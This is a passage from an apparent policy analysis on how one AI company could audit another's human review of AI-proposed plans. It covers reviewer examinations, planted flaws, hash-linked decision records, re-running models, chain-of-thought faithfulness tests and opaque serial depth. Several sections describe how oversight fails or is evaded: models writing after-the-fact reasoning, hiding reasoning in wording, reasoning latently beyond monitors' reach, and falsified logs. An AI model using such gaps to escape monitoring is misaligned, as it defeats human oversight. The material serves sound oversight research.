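The scheme would need two changes before B could use it on A's reviewers. Bodkin and colleagues ask only that the group collectively understand the work, with at least one person able to answer for each important aspect. That is reasonable for a large research project, but as a comprehension rule it would allow the battery plan. One reviewer could explain the batteries, another the depots and a third the milk, without any of them being able to say why the three belong together. B should require one named person to explain how the parts combine.

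The other change is that the auditors would not expect staff to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the field as a whole understands. Suppose A's system proposes a new training method, and the reviewer says that it worked on ten small models and that nobody knows why. She might well pass under the proposed grading. A and B should settle in the agreement whether such an answer shows that she understands the plan well enough to judge it. They could reasonably accept it when the method is for a small model that A can discard, but not when A is about to use the method on its most capable model.

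Nobody has piloted these examinations, so their error rate is unknown. Bodkin and colleagues hope that auditors who grade separately will agree at least 90% of the time. They expect a pilot of 22 audits to take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or about 45 hours each. At that rate, B can examine only a small random sample of A's 2,000 plans. If a quarter of the plans would fail, 17 examinations would give B a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only one plan in 20 would fail, B would need 90 examinations for the same chance, or about two years' work for one inspector. Many of A's plans would be simpler than a research project and quicker to examine.

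The obvious way to cheat is to rehearse the reviewers' answers. The short notice makes this harder, as do follow-up questions that the reviewers cannot have prepared for. B should also examine reviewers within a few days of the approval, because an honest reviewer who has forgotten the details will look much like one who never knew them. Bodkin and colleagues want failure to carry no penalty for individuals, so that staff will admit what they don't know. That will be harder between rivals, because each admission gives B evidence of a breach and A a reason to coach its staff.

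### Planting flaws

B can also test reviewers without their knowledge. It could submit an ice cream order that assumes a shop's freezer holds 400 litres when it holds 250, and see whether the reviewer notices. If nobody at A knows the plan is false, A might carry it out, but anyone who knows could warn the reviewers. A and B should therefore hold approved plans in a queue for a few hours and withdraw the false ones before A acts on them. Until then, only B needs to know which plans are false.

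Suppose B plants 20 flaws and the reviewers catch 18. That is 90%, but a score from 20 trials owes something to luck, and B should ask how poor the reviewers could be and still do this well. If they catch each flaw with probability *p*, the chance that they catch 18 or more is

190*p*¹⁸(1 − *p*)² + 20*p*¹⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*²⁰

If reviewers catch 18 of the 20 flaws in a test, B can claim with 95% confidence only that they catch at least about 72% of such flaws. If 100 of A's 2,000 weekly plans had flaws like these, reviewers who caught 72% would miss about 28 every week. Catching all 20 would raise the lower limit only to 86%. To show with the same confidence that reviewers catch at least 95%, B would need them to catch 59 out of 59.

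The calculation also assumes that the planted flaws are as hard to spot as the real ones. In the Python experiment, the share of people who fixed the defect ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the choice of flaws largely determines the score. A and B could each write half of the flaws and publish the results separately. B should also count the sound plans that reviewers reject, since a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every flaw.

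Reviewers may be unusually alert just after a mistake comes to light. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are very small, and the experiment showed no lasting benefit from the warning. If the effect is real, planting many flaws in one week would make A's reviewers look more careful than they usually are, so B should spread the flaws over several months.

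A reviewer with a checklist could find the wrong freezer size without understanding why the order made sense, and the battery plan may have contained no error to find. B should therefore also plant some opaque plans that look profitable but don't explain why their parts belong together. Reviewers should refuse these plans and ask for an explanation. Each one they approve is direct evidence that A's reviewers sign things they don't understand.

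### What AI helpers do to the results

Reviewers with six minutes per plan will want AI to help them, and it can. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged AI-written reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. One noted that the AI had found a problem in a paper's raw code, which a human reviewer would not have opened. But some of the scientists checked the AI's claims with another AI tool, and one wrote that a claim seemed correct but that they had not read all the code.

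How much a helper catches depends on the knowledge needed to spot the errors. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes experiments in which AI models reviewed short Python functions, each with one planted bug. Some of the bugs were errors only under the conventions of a particular trade. For example, one program called for aircraft maintenance when flying hours *and* flight cycles had both passed their limits, although either should have been enough. The models' detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending mostly on whether they could work out the convention from the code alone. Using models from different developers did not remove the pattern. Each experiment used only five functions, but such conventions are the sort of knowledge that A's reviewers are there to supply.

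Relying on a helper may also leave people knowing less. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average were not significantly faster. Because these developers were learning something new, a reviewer who already knows her field may lose less.

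A realistic test has to allow helpers, but it also has to show what reviewers understand without them. B could let reviewers use their normal tools on a plan and then question them without the tools. It could also give them a helper for only half of the planted flaws. If they catch 18 of 20 with the helper and 8 of 20 alone, most of their catches depend on it. That is not a breach if the reviewers can understand what the helper points out. For example, if it points out the freezer's capacity, the manager can see for herself that the ice cream won't fit, but a report of "low risk, recommend approval" doesn't help her understand the plan.

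### When A's specialists understand and B's inspectors do not

B's last test is to give the same plan to a second panel from outside A. If the panel can read the plan, explain it and predict how it would respond to changes, then the plan was at least possible to understand. This should work well for ice cream orders and most other plans.

Having B's inspectors study a plan themselves works badly for the plans that matter most. Suppose four of A's specialists approve a redesign of A's training methods, and three of B's inspectors study it for a week and still cannot say why it should work. The specialists may know things that take years to learn, or nobody may understand the plan and the specialists may have agreed on a story. B cannot find out which by studying the plan longer. The rule requires A's reviewers to understand the plan, so the inspectors' failure to understand it does not by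 itself show a breach.

B can narrow the question in a few ways. It can give its inspectors ten older plans from the same field that both sides agree are understandable. If they follow nine of those but only two of A's latest ten, A can less plausibly blame their lack of expertise. B can also use the prediction test, which an inspector can mark without understanding the plan. B picks the changes, the specialists seal their predictions, and A's system produces the results. If the specialists do no better than an engineer who has read only the summary, their claim to special knowledge looks weak. Finally, A's specialists could teach an inspector for a fixed number of days before she takes the test. That would settle some cases, but it would also teach a competitor about A's methods.

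B gains when A's reviewers fail and A gains when they pass, so neither should have the final word on an oral answer. A neutral panel of experts whom both sides accept would solve this problem, and it could apply one standard to both companies. Its members could grade separately first to show how often they disagree. They should also be tested on plans with planted flaws, since a persuasive plan can fool neutral experts too.

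But the panel would need as much expertise as A's specialists, and most people who could follow a redesign of a leading company's training methods probably work for A, B or another rival. Bodkin and colleagues describe the market for independent auditors with deep knowledge of advanced AI as new, small and mostly dependent on companies agreeing to take part. If the panel cannot follow the plan, B still has the same two explanations as before. Even if it can, A's own reviewers must still take the test, because the rule is about what they understood.

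Some plans will remain that only A's specialists claim to understand, and the agreement has to say whether A may act on them. Allowing all of them would let A get any plan approved by claiming that only its specialists can follow it, while allowing none would make A give up good plans because too few people understand them. A workable compromise would be a quota of, say, 20 such plans a week out of A's 2,000, provided that its specialists passed the prediction test on every one. Any plan beyond the quota would have to wait until somebody outside A understood it.

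## Checking that decision records are true and complete

B's tests of A's reviewers all begin with a plan from A's files. If A tidied up a plan after it was approved, B would be testing the reviewer on a document she never saw. If A left a plan out of its files, B would not test her on it. So B has to check whether A's decision records are true and whether any are missing.

### What a record must hold

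For each consequential plan, including the ones that reviewers refuse, A should keep:

- the plan as the system first proposed it, and every later version
- the exact model that proposed it, and the settings it ran under
- everything the model had in front of it, such as instructions, sales figures and web pages
- the reasoning text that the model wrote
- the names of the reviewers, what they saw, and when they opened and closed it
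- their questions and the answers they got
- the approval or refusal, with the time and any conditions
- each action that followed, with the time

A complete record includes refusals, because A could take a plan that one reviewer rejected to a more lenient one. It also includes the first version of the plan, because A might add the persuasive reasons only after the reviewer asks for them.

A model's name is not enough to identify it. Developers often round off a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) so that it takes up less memory, and the rounding can be done in many ways. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) describes four attempts to rebuild one published, rounded model from the information its makers had disclosed. The attempts produced three different files, none of which matched the published one. A's record must therefore identify the exact file that A ran.

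Baker and colleagues estimate that storing a model's inputs and outputs for a month adds about 0.01% or less to the cost of running it. But A would have to keep them much longer than companies usually do. According to *Beyond Training*, OpenAI by default keeps the logs it uses to detect customers' misuse for 30 days, and Google keeps its standard logs for 90.

### Making later changes visible

A can protect its records against later changes with a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the file, or to find a second file with the same string. The procedure would run like this:

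1. When A's system proposes a plan, A's software computes the hash of the plan and its inputs.
2. When a reviewer opens the plan, the software writes a new entry that includes the previous hash, and then computes the hash of that entry. Every hash now depends on everything before it.
3. The software does the same for each question, the approval and each action.
4. Once an hour, A sends the latest hash to a neutral body, which stores it with the time.
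5. When B asks for a record, A hands it over with the hashes that link it to the next deposit. B recomputes them and compares the result with the hash that the neutral body holds.

Suppose that in March a reviewer spent 12 minutes on the 200-page redesign of A's training methods before approving it. When B asks for the record in June, A changes "12 minutes" to "four hours". The altered entry's hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. A could recompute every later hash in its own files, but it cannot change the hash it deposited on the day of the approval. If A deposits a hash every hour, it has at most an hour to rewrite an entry undetected.

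The deposits also establish the order of events. If A deposited the hash of an approval on Thursday and the price of milk went up on Wednesday, nobody approved the increase beforehand. The neutral body learns almost nothing from the hashes, although it could guess a very short entry by hashing both "approved" and "refused" and seeing which hash matches. A can prevent this by adding a random number to each entry before hashing it.

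None of this helps if the entry was false to begin with. If the reviewer falsely types "four hours" on the Tuesday, the hash will still match in June. But A would have to lie about the plan before it knew whether B would ever ask for it, and B can compare the entry with files that A's staff keep for other reasons, such as calendars and door-badge logs.

### Running the model again

B also needs to know whether the declared model generated the text in the record. A matching hash cannot show this if A computed the hash, so B has to repeat some of the computation.

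A language model gives a score to every token it might write next. In many systems, the software then adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total, which means the token *i* with the largest value of

ℓᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the model's score for the token, *g*ᵢ is the noise, and *T* is a setting called the temperature, which controls how much the noise matters. The noise comes from a generator that starts from a number called the seed. Anyone who has the seed can produce the same noise.

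Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, use the sampling seed to check logged text. The verifier feeds the prompt and the whole logged answer into a trusted copy of the model, which is often three to five times faster than generating the answer again. At each position, the verifier works out which token the model would have picked with that seed and compares it with the token in the log. In their experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched.

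Rerunning a model may not reproduce every logged token, even when the log is honest, because computers round numbers and the sum of several rounded numbers depends slightly on the order in which they are added. That order can change with the type of chip and the number of requests the machine is handling at once. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times with no random noise and got 80 different answers. Their method therefore measures how far each logged token fell short of the expected one and compares the average with that of honest runs. Within 300 tokens, it could distinguish almost perfectly between a model and a copy with heavily rounded weights. Small changes were harder to detect. When honest runs of one model came from two types of chip, the variation between the chips partly hid a slight change in the model's temperature setting, which controls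 how random its output is.

The seed matters because A might want to replace the reasoning text. Some other methods require the company to supply a fingerprint of the model's internal numbers and check that it fits the text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a company could write any text, run it through the model and supply a genuine fingerprint. An employee of A could write a sensible reason for the battery plan and pass that test. That text would fail the test with the seed, because the model would have picked different words. The neutral body should issue the seeds, since otherwise A could try thousands until the model happened to write something persuasive.

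A could also find the battery plan with an undeclared model and then ask the declared model to propose it. The re-run would match perfectly, so B should also read the inputs and look for instructions that already contain the plan. Even then, no re-run can show whether the model's written reasoning reflects the computation behind the plan.

### Which methods work today

Ordinary software can already link and timestamp hashes. Re-running the model also works today if the verifier has a copy, and Karvonen and colleagues have released a free tool for it. Both sides' software must match even in small details. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) mentions a program that skips the random draw when only one token is left to choose from, which can put the two machines' random numbers out of sync.

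Exact matches are also becoming feasible. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), NVIDIA chips can reproduce outputs exactly and at full speed if the software avoids one class of operations and the record includes details such as the exact weights and how many requests the chip processed together. Another approach is to use whole numbers, which computers add without rounding. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical results for a small model on an Apple chip and an AMD server processor.

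The main obstacle is that A won't give B its model. The two could re-run samples on a small group of computers that both had inspected, but Baker and colleagues list building such computers as work still to be done. Cryptographic signatures don't solve the problem, because the company that signs is the one under suspicion. Anthropic and Google already attach signatures to their models' reasoning, but *Beyond Training* notes that these let the company recognise its own text and don't prove anything to an outsider.

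A mathematical proof could show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model. In one large run in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the prover took about 13.9 hours for a single answer, and a verifier without the model's weights checked the proof in 46 seconds. That delay might be acceptable for a few plans a year. *Beyond Training* estimates that such proofs need roughly five to ten years of research before companies can use them routinely. It also rates 20 methods of governing AI models in use and finds none adequate against a state that runs its own systems. If A is a state, B should treat a successful re-run as weaker evidence.

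### Sealed records for weapons

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposed a similar scheme for weapons, which would check after an attack whether a person had ordered it. Armed drones can attack under remote control or on their own, and the difference may lie only in the software. Inspectors can't tell which by reading the software, because armed forces would find that too intrusive and could load a different version the next day.

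The state would record and keep what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes for the operator and the responsible commander. A "glass box" on the console, so called because its hardware and software would be open to inspection, would store a hash of the record and the time of the command. Gubrud and Altmann call the hash and time together a "use of force identifier". The console would send the identifier to a second glass box on the weapon, which would separately log the time of firing. If the weapon fired before the command, or its box held no identifier, the order to fire could not have come from that console. Inspectors from a treaty body would collect the identifiers on visits and could later demand the full record of a suspicious attack.

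Altmann returned to the scheme eleven years later in *Verification Is Possible* (2024). He suggests that the treaty body should pick attacks to check, at random or on challenge, and wait some months, probably not much more than a year, so that the record no longer helps an enemy. The hashing could use existing software, but the glass boxes still need development and testing. He also says that researchers should systematically study ways of cheating.

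A and B could use most of this weapons scheme. A would keep its records, a neutral body would hold the hashes, and separate logs would cover the approval and the action. The scheme also records what the operator saw, which is sensible because Gubrud and Altmann want the commander to have enough information to judge a target without relying on a machine's assessment, and an investigator can check that from the record. But the record would prove only that somebody gave the command. An operator who approved every target without judging it would still leave a complete record, as would a reviewer who signed every plan without understanding it.

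It is also easier to put a box on a weapon than on a company. Firing a missile is a physical event that a sensor can detect, and the treaty body would have a register of every remotely operated weapon. A's systems, however, act by sending messages, changing files and starting training runs, so A would have to log every point at which a plan can take effect to get the equivalent of the second box.

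### Correct records and missing ones

Baker and colleagues want inspectors to check that declarations are correct, meaning that everything in them is true, and complete, meaning that nothing is missing. They adapted their framework from that of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Before the Gulf War of 1991, the agency's inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and found no sign that any had been diverted, but Iraq was also running a secret programme to enrich uranium.

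B can test whether the records are correct by sampling them. Suppose A logged 2,000 plans in a week, A's reviewers did not understand 20 of them, and B picks 300 at random. Each of the 20 has an 85% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all of them are left out is about 0.85²⁰, or 4%. The sample therefore has about a 96% chance of including at least one.

B's panel must also recognise the problem when it sees it. If it does so 70% of the time, each of the 20 plans has a 10.5% chance of being picked and recognised, and B's chance of catching at least one falls to about 89%. This assumes the panel's mistakes are independent. If instead a single coaching trick always fools the panel, and there is a 30% chance A has found it, B's chance falls to 70% of 96%, or about 67%.

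One inspector would need about seven years to do 300 examinations at Bodkin and colleagues' 45 hours each, and those would cover only one week of A's plans. But B's confidence depends almost entirely on the size of the sample rather than the number of records, as *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* points out for re-running. B could therefore examine six plans a week, or 300 in a 50-week year. If reviewers misunderstood 1% of the year's 100,000 plans, B would still have an 88% chance of catching at least one.

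B is much less likely to catch A if A cheats rarely. If A's reviewers failed to understand only 20 plans in the whole year, the same 300 examinations would have about a 4% chance of catching at least one. Those 20 might be the plans that mattered most, so B should sample some subjects more heavily. If all 20 were among 400 plans to change A's training methods, and B used 100 of its 300 examinations on those, its chance would rise to about 98%. A could respond by labelling a change to its training methods as routine maintenance, so B should use some examinations to check the labels.

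These figures apply only to plans that A logged. B can't find an unlogged plan by sampling the records, however large the sample. Linked hashes would expose a record that A deleted, because the next hash would no longer match, but they can't reveal a plan that A never entered.

### From the action back to the record

B can avoid part of this problem by starting from what A did. It picks an action or a result, such as a product release, a price change or a new contract, and demands the record behind it. In the supermarket's case, B would notice that the price of milk had gone up by two pence in the north and ask for the plan, the review and an approval whose hash A had deposited before the price changed.

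B should choose the actions to trace from sources that A does not prepare for B. Shop prices and release notes are public, and the agreement could let B draw at random from payments, suppliers' invoices, changes to A's code and the list of training runs. If A has no record for 1% of these actions, tracing 300 of them gives B a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. This is also much cheaper than examining reviewers, because B doesn't need a panel of experts to see that a record is missing.

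Altmann lists two signs that should prompt a demand for records, and both apply here. One is a reaction too fast for a person, such as A changing its prices three minutes after B does. The other is more activity than the declared staff could have directed. If A's 50 reviewers would have needed 80-hour weeks to approve everything B can see A doing, some of it probably went unreviewed.

In several situations, B cannot trace a system's plans. Some plans lead to no visible action, as when a system advises A not to release a product and A follows the advice. In other cases B can see the action but not where it came from. Suppose a manager reads the system's advice on her phone, raises the price of milk by two pence, and says that it was her own idea. The rule still applies, but A has no record to produce and an innocent explanation for its absence. B can do little more than ask her how she chose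 that amount.

A can also write records so vague that they fit almost any action. If a reviewer approved a plan to "adjust dairy prices by up to five pence this quarter", A could cite it to justify nearly any price of milk. The agreement should require each record to describe the approved actions precisely enough for B to tell them from unapproved ones.

Some actions leave traces only in A's own systems, such as an AI system's choice of which experiments to run overnight. For these, B depends on A for the list of actions as well as the records. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI chips could keep a tamper-resistant count of the certificates they issue for their work, so that A could not discard any without detection. This would help, but it counts computing jobs, and one job may contain many plans or none. It also doesn't cover machines that A has not declared. Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can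 an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, therefore recommend combining sealed records with each state's own intelligence and routine inspections of the places where such weapons are made, kept and used.

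## Checking that the written reasoning is the reasoning the system used

A re-run can confirm that the declared model wrote the reasoning in A's records, but not that the model chose the plan for those reasons. The ice cream system, for example, might cite the forecast only because managers approve plans that mention the weather.

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the result. B needs evidence that the chain of thought is faithful for the plans that matter most.

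### Explanations written to fit an answer

A model may settle on an answer as soon as it has read the request and then write a plausible case for it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes a way to look for such explanations. Testers add a cue to the request, such as a hint that a particular answer is right. If the cue changes the answer but the written reasoning never mentions it, the model has left out something that influenced the answer.

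In other cases the model needs the extra computing it does while writing, but the words don't describe that computing. Testers can cut or alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes as it should. Models can also hide reasoning in the exact wording of text that reads normally, so testers can also reword the text and check whether the model's performance drops. Davies and Bearman recommend using all of these tests, since none catches every kind of unfaithfulness.

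B could use cues and edits to test A's plans if a neutral body re-ran samples on computers that both sides had inspected. To test for a cue, the neutral body would run the ice cream request with and without the manager's history of approvals in the inputs. If the system orders 30% more only when the history is included, but its reasoning mentions only the weather, that reasoning is an after-the-fact explanation.

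The neutral body would test the effect of an edit by changing the forecast in the model's written reasoning from 31 degrees to 22 and letting the model continue from there. If the model still orders 30% more in 17 of 20 runs, compared with 18 of 20 with the original text, the forecast in the reasoning made little difference to the order.

B should be careful with such results. The same model can produce different plans from the same request, so a single run is weak evidence. A model might also reasonably ignore the altered forecast because it can still see the real one in its inputs. A and B should agree on what happens when a plan fails the check. A reasonable remedy would be to send the plan back to the reviewers with the missing reason included, since they might approve the ice cream order anyway.

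### Faithfulness and monitorability need separate evidence

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that a model's faithful reasoning may not be enough for a monitor to catch bad behaviour, and that a monitor catching bad behaviour doesn't show that the reasoning is faithful. They support this with two experiments on models whose weights anyone can download.

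In one experiment, DeepSeek-14B looked for security flaws in 200 pieces of code. The researchers trained simple classifiers to tell from the model's internal states whether its written analysis identified a flaw. These worked well, but classifiers that saw only the text did about as well. The researchers then erased the pattern that the internal-state classifier had found and ran the model again. Its verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they erased a random pattern. This is some evidence that the pattern contributed to the verdicts, though the difference was borderline statistically significant.

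The next test was whether a monitor could judge the analyses. A jury of three OpenAI models saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and the correct answer, and rated each analysis as correct, partly correct or incorrect. It chose the right rating 42% of the time, while a monitor that always answered "correct" would have scored 53%. The jury recognised only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses by DeepSeek-14B and two larger models. In one case all three jurors accepted a claim that null characters inside a string would cause an overflow. A human expert rejected it because every function involved stops at the same null character.

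Two people who judged the same material agreed moderately, at 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The jury's agreement with each of them was about 0.15. So people could get more from the material than the jury did, and B should not conclude that A's reasoning is unfaithful just because B's own AI tools fail.

In the other experiment, a monitor succeeded. The researchers gave DeepSeek-14B multiple-choice questions and sometimes added that an expert endorsed a wrong option. On a question about Pope Urban II and Jerusalem, the model correctly chose pilgrimage, but it switched to trade routes when told that a Stanford professor favoured them. It made this kind of switch on 48 questions. A monitor sorted 22 cases without error into those where the expert had swayed the model and those where it hadn't, a result that guessing would produce about once in four million attempts.

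However, a rule that looked only at the final answer did as well as the monitor, because every swayed answer was the wrong option that the expert had supposedly endorsed, so the monitor didn't need the reasoning. About 73% of the chains of thought mentioned the expert, but seven attempts to find the part of the model responsible for the switch all failed. Li and colleagues conclude only that nobody had shown the reasoning to be faithful, not that it was unfaithful.

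These experiments were small and used models well behind the best ones, and Li and colleagues accept that stronger monitors may do better. But a higher score for the jury would not show that the reasoning was faithful.

B therefore needs evidence of both monitorability and faithfulness. To test monitorability, it needs cases with known answers, a named monitor and a baseline for that monitor to beat. B can run this test by planting flaws in plans, without seeing inside A's model. To establish faithfulness, Li and colleagues want evidence that the model's internal states contain the content of a reasoning step and that this content contributes to the output. Getting this evidence means intervening in the model itself, which A is unlikely to let a rival do.

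B also has to test the model's raw reasoning, which Li and colleagues distinguish from the summaries that some developers release in its place. A summary may leave out doubts and reversals, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. If A's reviewers read only a summary, they may have understood a tidied version of the reasoning, so B should compare the summary with the raw text in the decision record.

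Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about a chain of thought should list each link in the argument and mark it as supported, unsupported or assumed. Suppose the manager passed her prediction test, the logs match the order, and editing the forecast changed the order as expected, but nobody has looked inside the model. The link between the model's computation and its written reasoning is then only assumed. B could conclude that the manager understood the system's plan, provided that assumption holds. If the cue test had shown that her approval history drove the order, B could not draw that conclusion, however well she did on the prediction test.

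### How much a model can work out without writing it down

Testing plans one at a time is slow, so B would also like to know how much reasoning A's model could do without writing any of it down. B can estimate this from the model's opaque serial depth. A model with low depth can work out a complicated plan only by writing down some of the steps, while a model with very high depth could work out the whole plan silently and then write almost anything.

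Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the model as a circuit of simple operations, most of which combine two numbers. Depth is the number of operations that must happen one after another. Adding eight numbers has a depth of three, because pairs can be added at the same time, leaving four sums, then two, then one. Adding 8,192 numbers has a depth of only 13. The count restarts each time the model writes a token that people can read.

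In September 2026 Redwood Research published a version of the measure that defines "readable" more precisely. The model must have learned to produce its tokens from material that people can understand, such as text or code. Its developers must not add tokens whose meaning the model learns during training, or alter the model so that ordinary words stand for some other kind of data. Without this last condition, A could translate a model's internal states into English-looking text and back at every step, then claim that the model reasons in words.

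For a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, Redwood's approximate formula is

depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

where *L* is the number of layers, *d* is the hidden size (how many numbers the model uses to represent each token within a layer), and *S* is the sequence length, the number of tokens it can process together. The brackets mean rounding up. The formula assumes that each token can draw on all the earlier ones. Of the 17, seven come from sums over about 128 numbers, two from a part of each layer that is four times as wide as the hidden size, and eight from smaller steps.

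In a model with 60 layers, a hidden size of 8,192 and a sequence length of 1,048,576, each layer contributes 4 × 13 + 20 + 17 = 89 to the depth, since log₂ 8,192 is 13 and log₂ 1,048,576 is 20. The whole model has a depth of 60 × 89 = 5,340. Doubling the number of layers would double that depth, while doubling the sequence length would add only 60.

A model that writes 10,000 tokens of ordinary reasoning still has a depth of 5,340, because the count restarts at every token. If it reasons in latent states instead, the count doesn't restart, so the depth grows with each step. The depth also grows if the model repeats all its layers before writing each token.

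| How the 60-layer model runs | Depth |
|---|---|
| Writes a readable token after every pass | 5,340 |
| Repeats its layers twice per token | 10,680 |
| Repeats its layers three times per token | 16,020 |
| Repeats its layers four times per token | 21,360 |
| Takes 100 latent reasoning steps | 534,000 |

Redwood found no open-weight chain-of-thought model with a depth above 17,000, and would be surprised if any commercial model with a secret design had more than twice that. The model with 100 latent steps is about 31 times the ceiling, so B is unlikely to mistake it for an ordinary one. But A could make its 60-layer model three times as deep and still stay under 17,000, so B should also compare each of A's models with the one before it. Redwood estimates that ordinary growth would double depth only every three or four years, so A should have to explain any model twice as deep as the last.

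These figures can't be compared with the 10,000 threshold in the definition of neuralese discussed earlier, because that threshold counts whole matrix multiplications. Even counts of the same kind can differ widely. For the smallest Gemma 3 model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of at most 4,490 by hand, while their free software gave 5,728. Redwood, which allows each operation to do more, got 1,954.

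A could choose whichever method gave the lowest number. To prevent this, Redwood proposes reporting depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, counted in the same way. The published Gemma figures suggest that this would work, since the largest Gemma 3 model is 2.6 times as deep as the smallest whether depth is calculated by hand or by software.

### What the depth figure misses

Redwood left the effects of ordinary training out of its measure so that a company could calculate depth before training a model. The depth therefore stays the same if training makes the chain of thought unreadable, or readable but unfaithful. A model with a depth of 5,340 might be able to settle a plan as simple as the ice cream order before writing a word, so a low figure is most reassuring for plans that need many steps of reasoning.

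Redwood lists several other gaps in the measure. It does not detect when models that already do a lot of latent reasoning switch from sending each other text to sending latent states. Agents can also share parts of their working memory in ways that add little depth but make them much harder to monitor. Some models revise a whole passage at once instead of writing it from left to right. Redwood counts these as shallow if only text passes between revisions, although it expects their reasoning to be harder to follow. A shallow model trained on the output of a deep one may pick up abilities it could not have learned by itself, so Redwood wants companies to disclose such training.

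The measure can also raise a false alarm. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a high depth mainly because each of its 61 layers runs two small routines that add 100 steps apiece, or 12,200 in all. Each routine takes in only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it couldn't do dangerous reasoning. Redwood calls this a flaw in its definition of depth. It is less sure about Kimi-K3, whose way of passing information between tokens also adds depth. It finds that model somewhat concerning, but probably less so than one that got the same depth from extra layers.

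B should ask questions when the figure is high and can spend more of its time elsewhere when it is low. A deep model should also get more of the cue and edit tests, because its written reasoning is weaker evidence of how it reached a plan.

### What developers have disclosed

Developers' own reports suggest that written reasoning is becoming less useful to monitors. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the model's system card, a safety report, described "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the card reported significantly lower monitorability than for GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, even when the monitor saw the full context. The card also describes a much larger set of tasks that Astra can complete without any chain of thought,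 according to Davies and Bearman.

OpenAI cautions that its findings about evasion come largely from tests in which the model was instructed to evade monitoring. It also reports that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. But a later revision of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI's promise to deploy the model with additional chain-of-thought monitoring, but this monitoring is less useful if the chain of thought has become less informative.

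Nobody outside OpenAI knows why monitorability fell. Its chief scientist said that the depth of computation in its current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Redwood points out that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. A could make a similarly true but unhelpful statement, so the agreement should name the model A must use for comparison.

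According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its past models, though the company still considered the model's reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic has raised concerns about its Mythos models and publishes scores for unfaithful reasoning, which have been improving in its newer models. Davies and Bearman cite a January 2026 brief on monitorability from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as a sign that most leading developers consider the subject important.

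Davies and Bearman want developers to give qualified outsiders access to raw reasoning and basic design details, and to report how readable the reasoning is, how faithful it is, what share of harmful behaviour escapes the monitors, and how much better monitors do with the reasoning than with the actions alone. They would score readability from 0 to 4, using an AI grader checked against human ratings. The comparison with actions alone would have exposed the problem in the false-expert experiment, where the reasoning added nothing.

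B could check readability more crudely with perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If the language model gave each token a probability of one in eight, the text's perplexity would be 8. B could use the same language model to score the reasoning of each of A's models in turn. A steady rise in perplexity would suggest that A's systems were drifting away from ordinary language, though a more technical subject could also raise it.

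Davies and Bearman checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish. They conclude that the full set of disclosures is feasible, since at least one developer has reported each item. That is a little generous, because they found that all three companies fully disclose only how much the reasoning helps monitors, and partially disclose everything else. Developers also use different tests and definitions, so their scores can't be compared.

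The proposal lets developers choose the tests, partly to make it harder for them to train towards a particular score. This may suit voluntary disclosure, but B would struggle to compare A's results with its own. A and B should agree on the kinds of test in advance and let the neutral body choose the cases. They should also agree on what happens if the scores fall, because OpenAI disclosed Astra's lower monitorability and released the model anyway.

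### Whether staff interviews could verify depth

A may be willing to tell B how deep its models are but not how it designed them, and developers are wary of showing designs even to outside evaluators. Redwood Research suggests that a third party could verify a model's depth without seeing its design. Interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false claims to the third party "could be sufficient". Redwood spends one sentence on this idea and doesn't describe a trial of it.

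The idea is plausible because depth depends on a few facts that engineers need for their work. An interviewer could ask how many layers the model has, how often it repeats them, and whether anything except text passes from one step to the next or from one agent to another. She could question several people separately and compare their answers, so a false figure would go undetected only if they all gave the same false answer.

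The reporting channel is more likely to expose a false figure from A when more people know the truth. Suppose each person who knows has a 5% chance of reporting it, and they decide independently. If 30 people know, the chance of at least one report is about 79%. If A has limited that knowledge to five people, it is about 23%. People who work closely together may all stay silent for the same reason, such as loyalty or shares in the company, which would lower both chances.

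Engineers may also answer honestly and still be wrong about the model in use. If the number of loops is a setting, the design team could say "two" while the team running the model has set it to six. The interviewer should therefore speak to both teams, and the decision records should include the setting.

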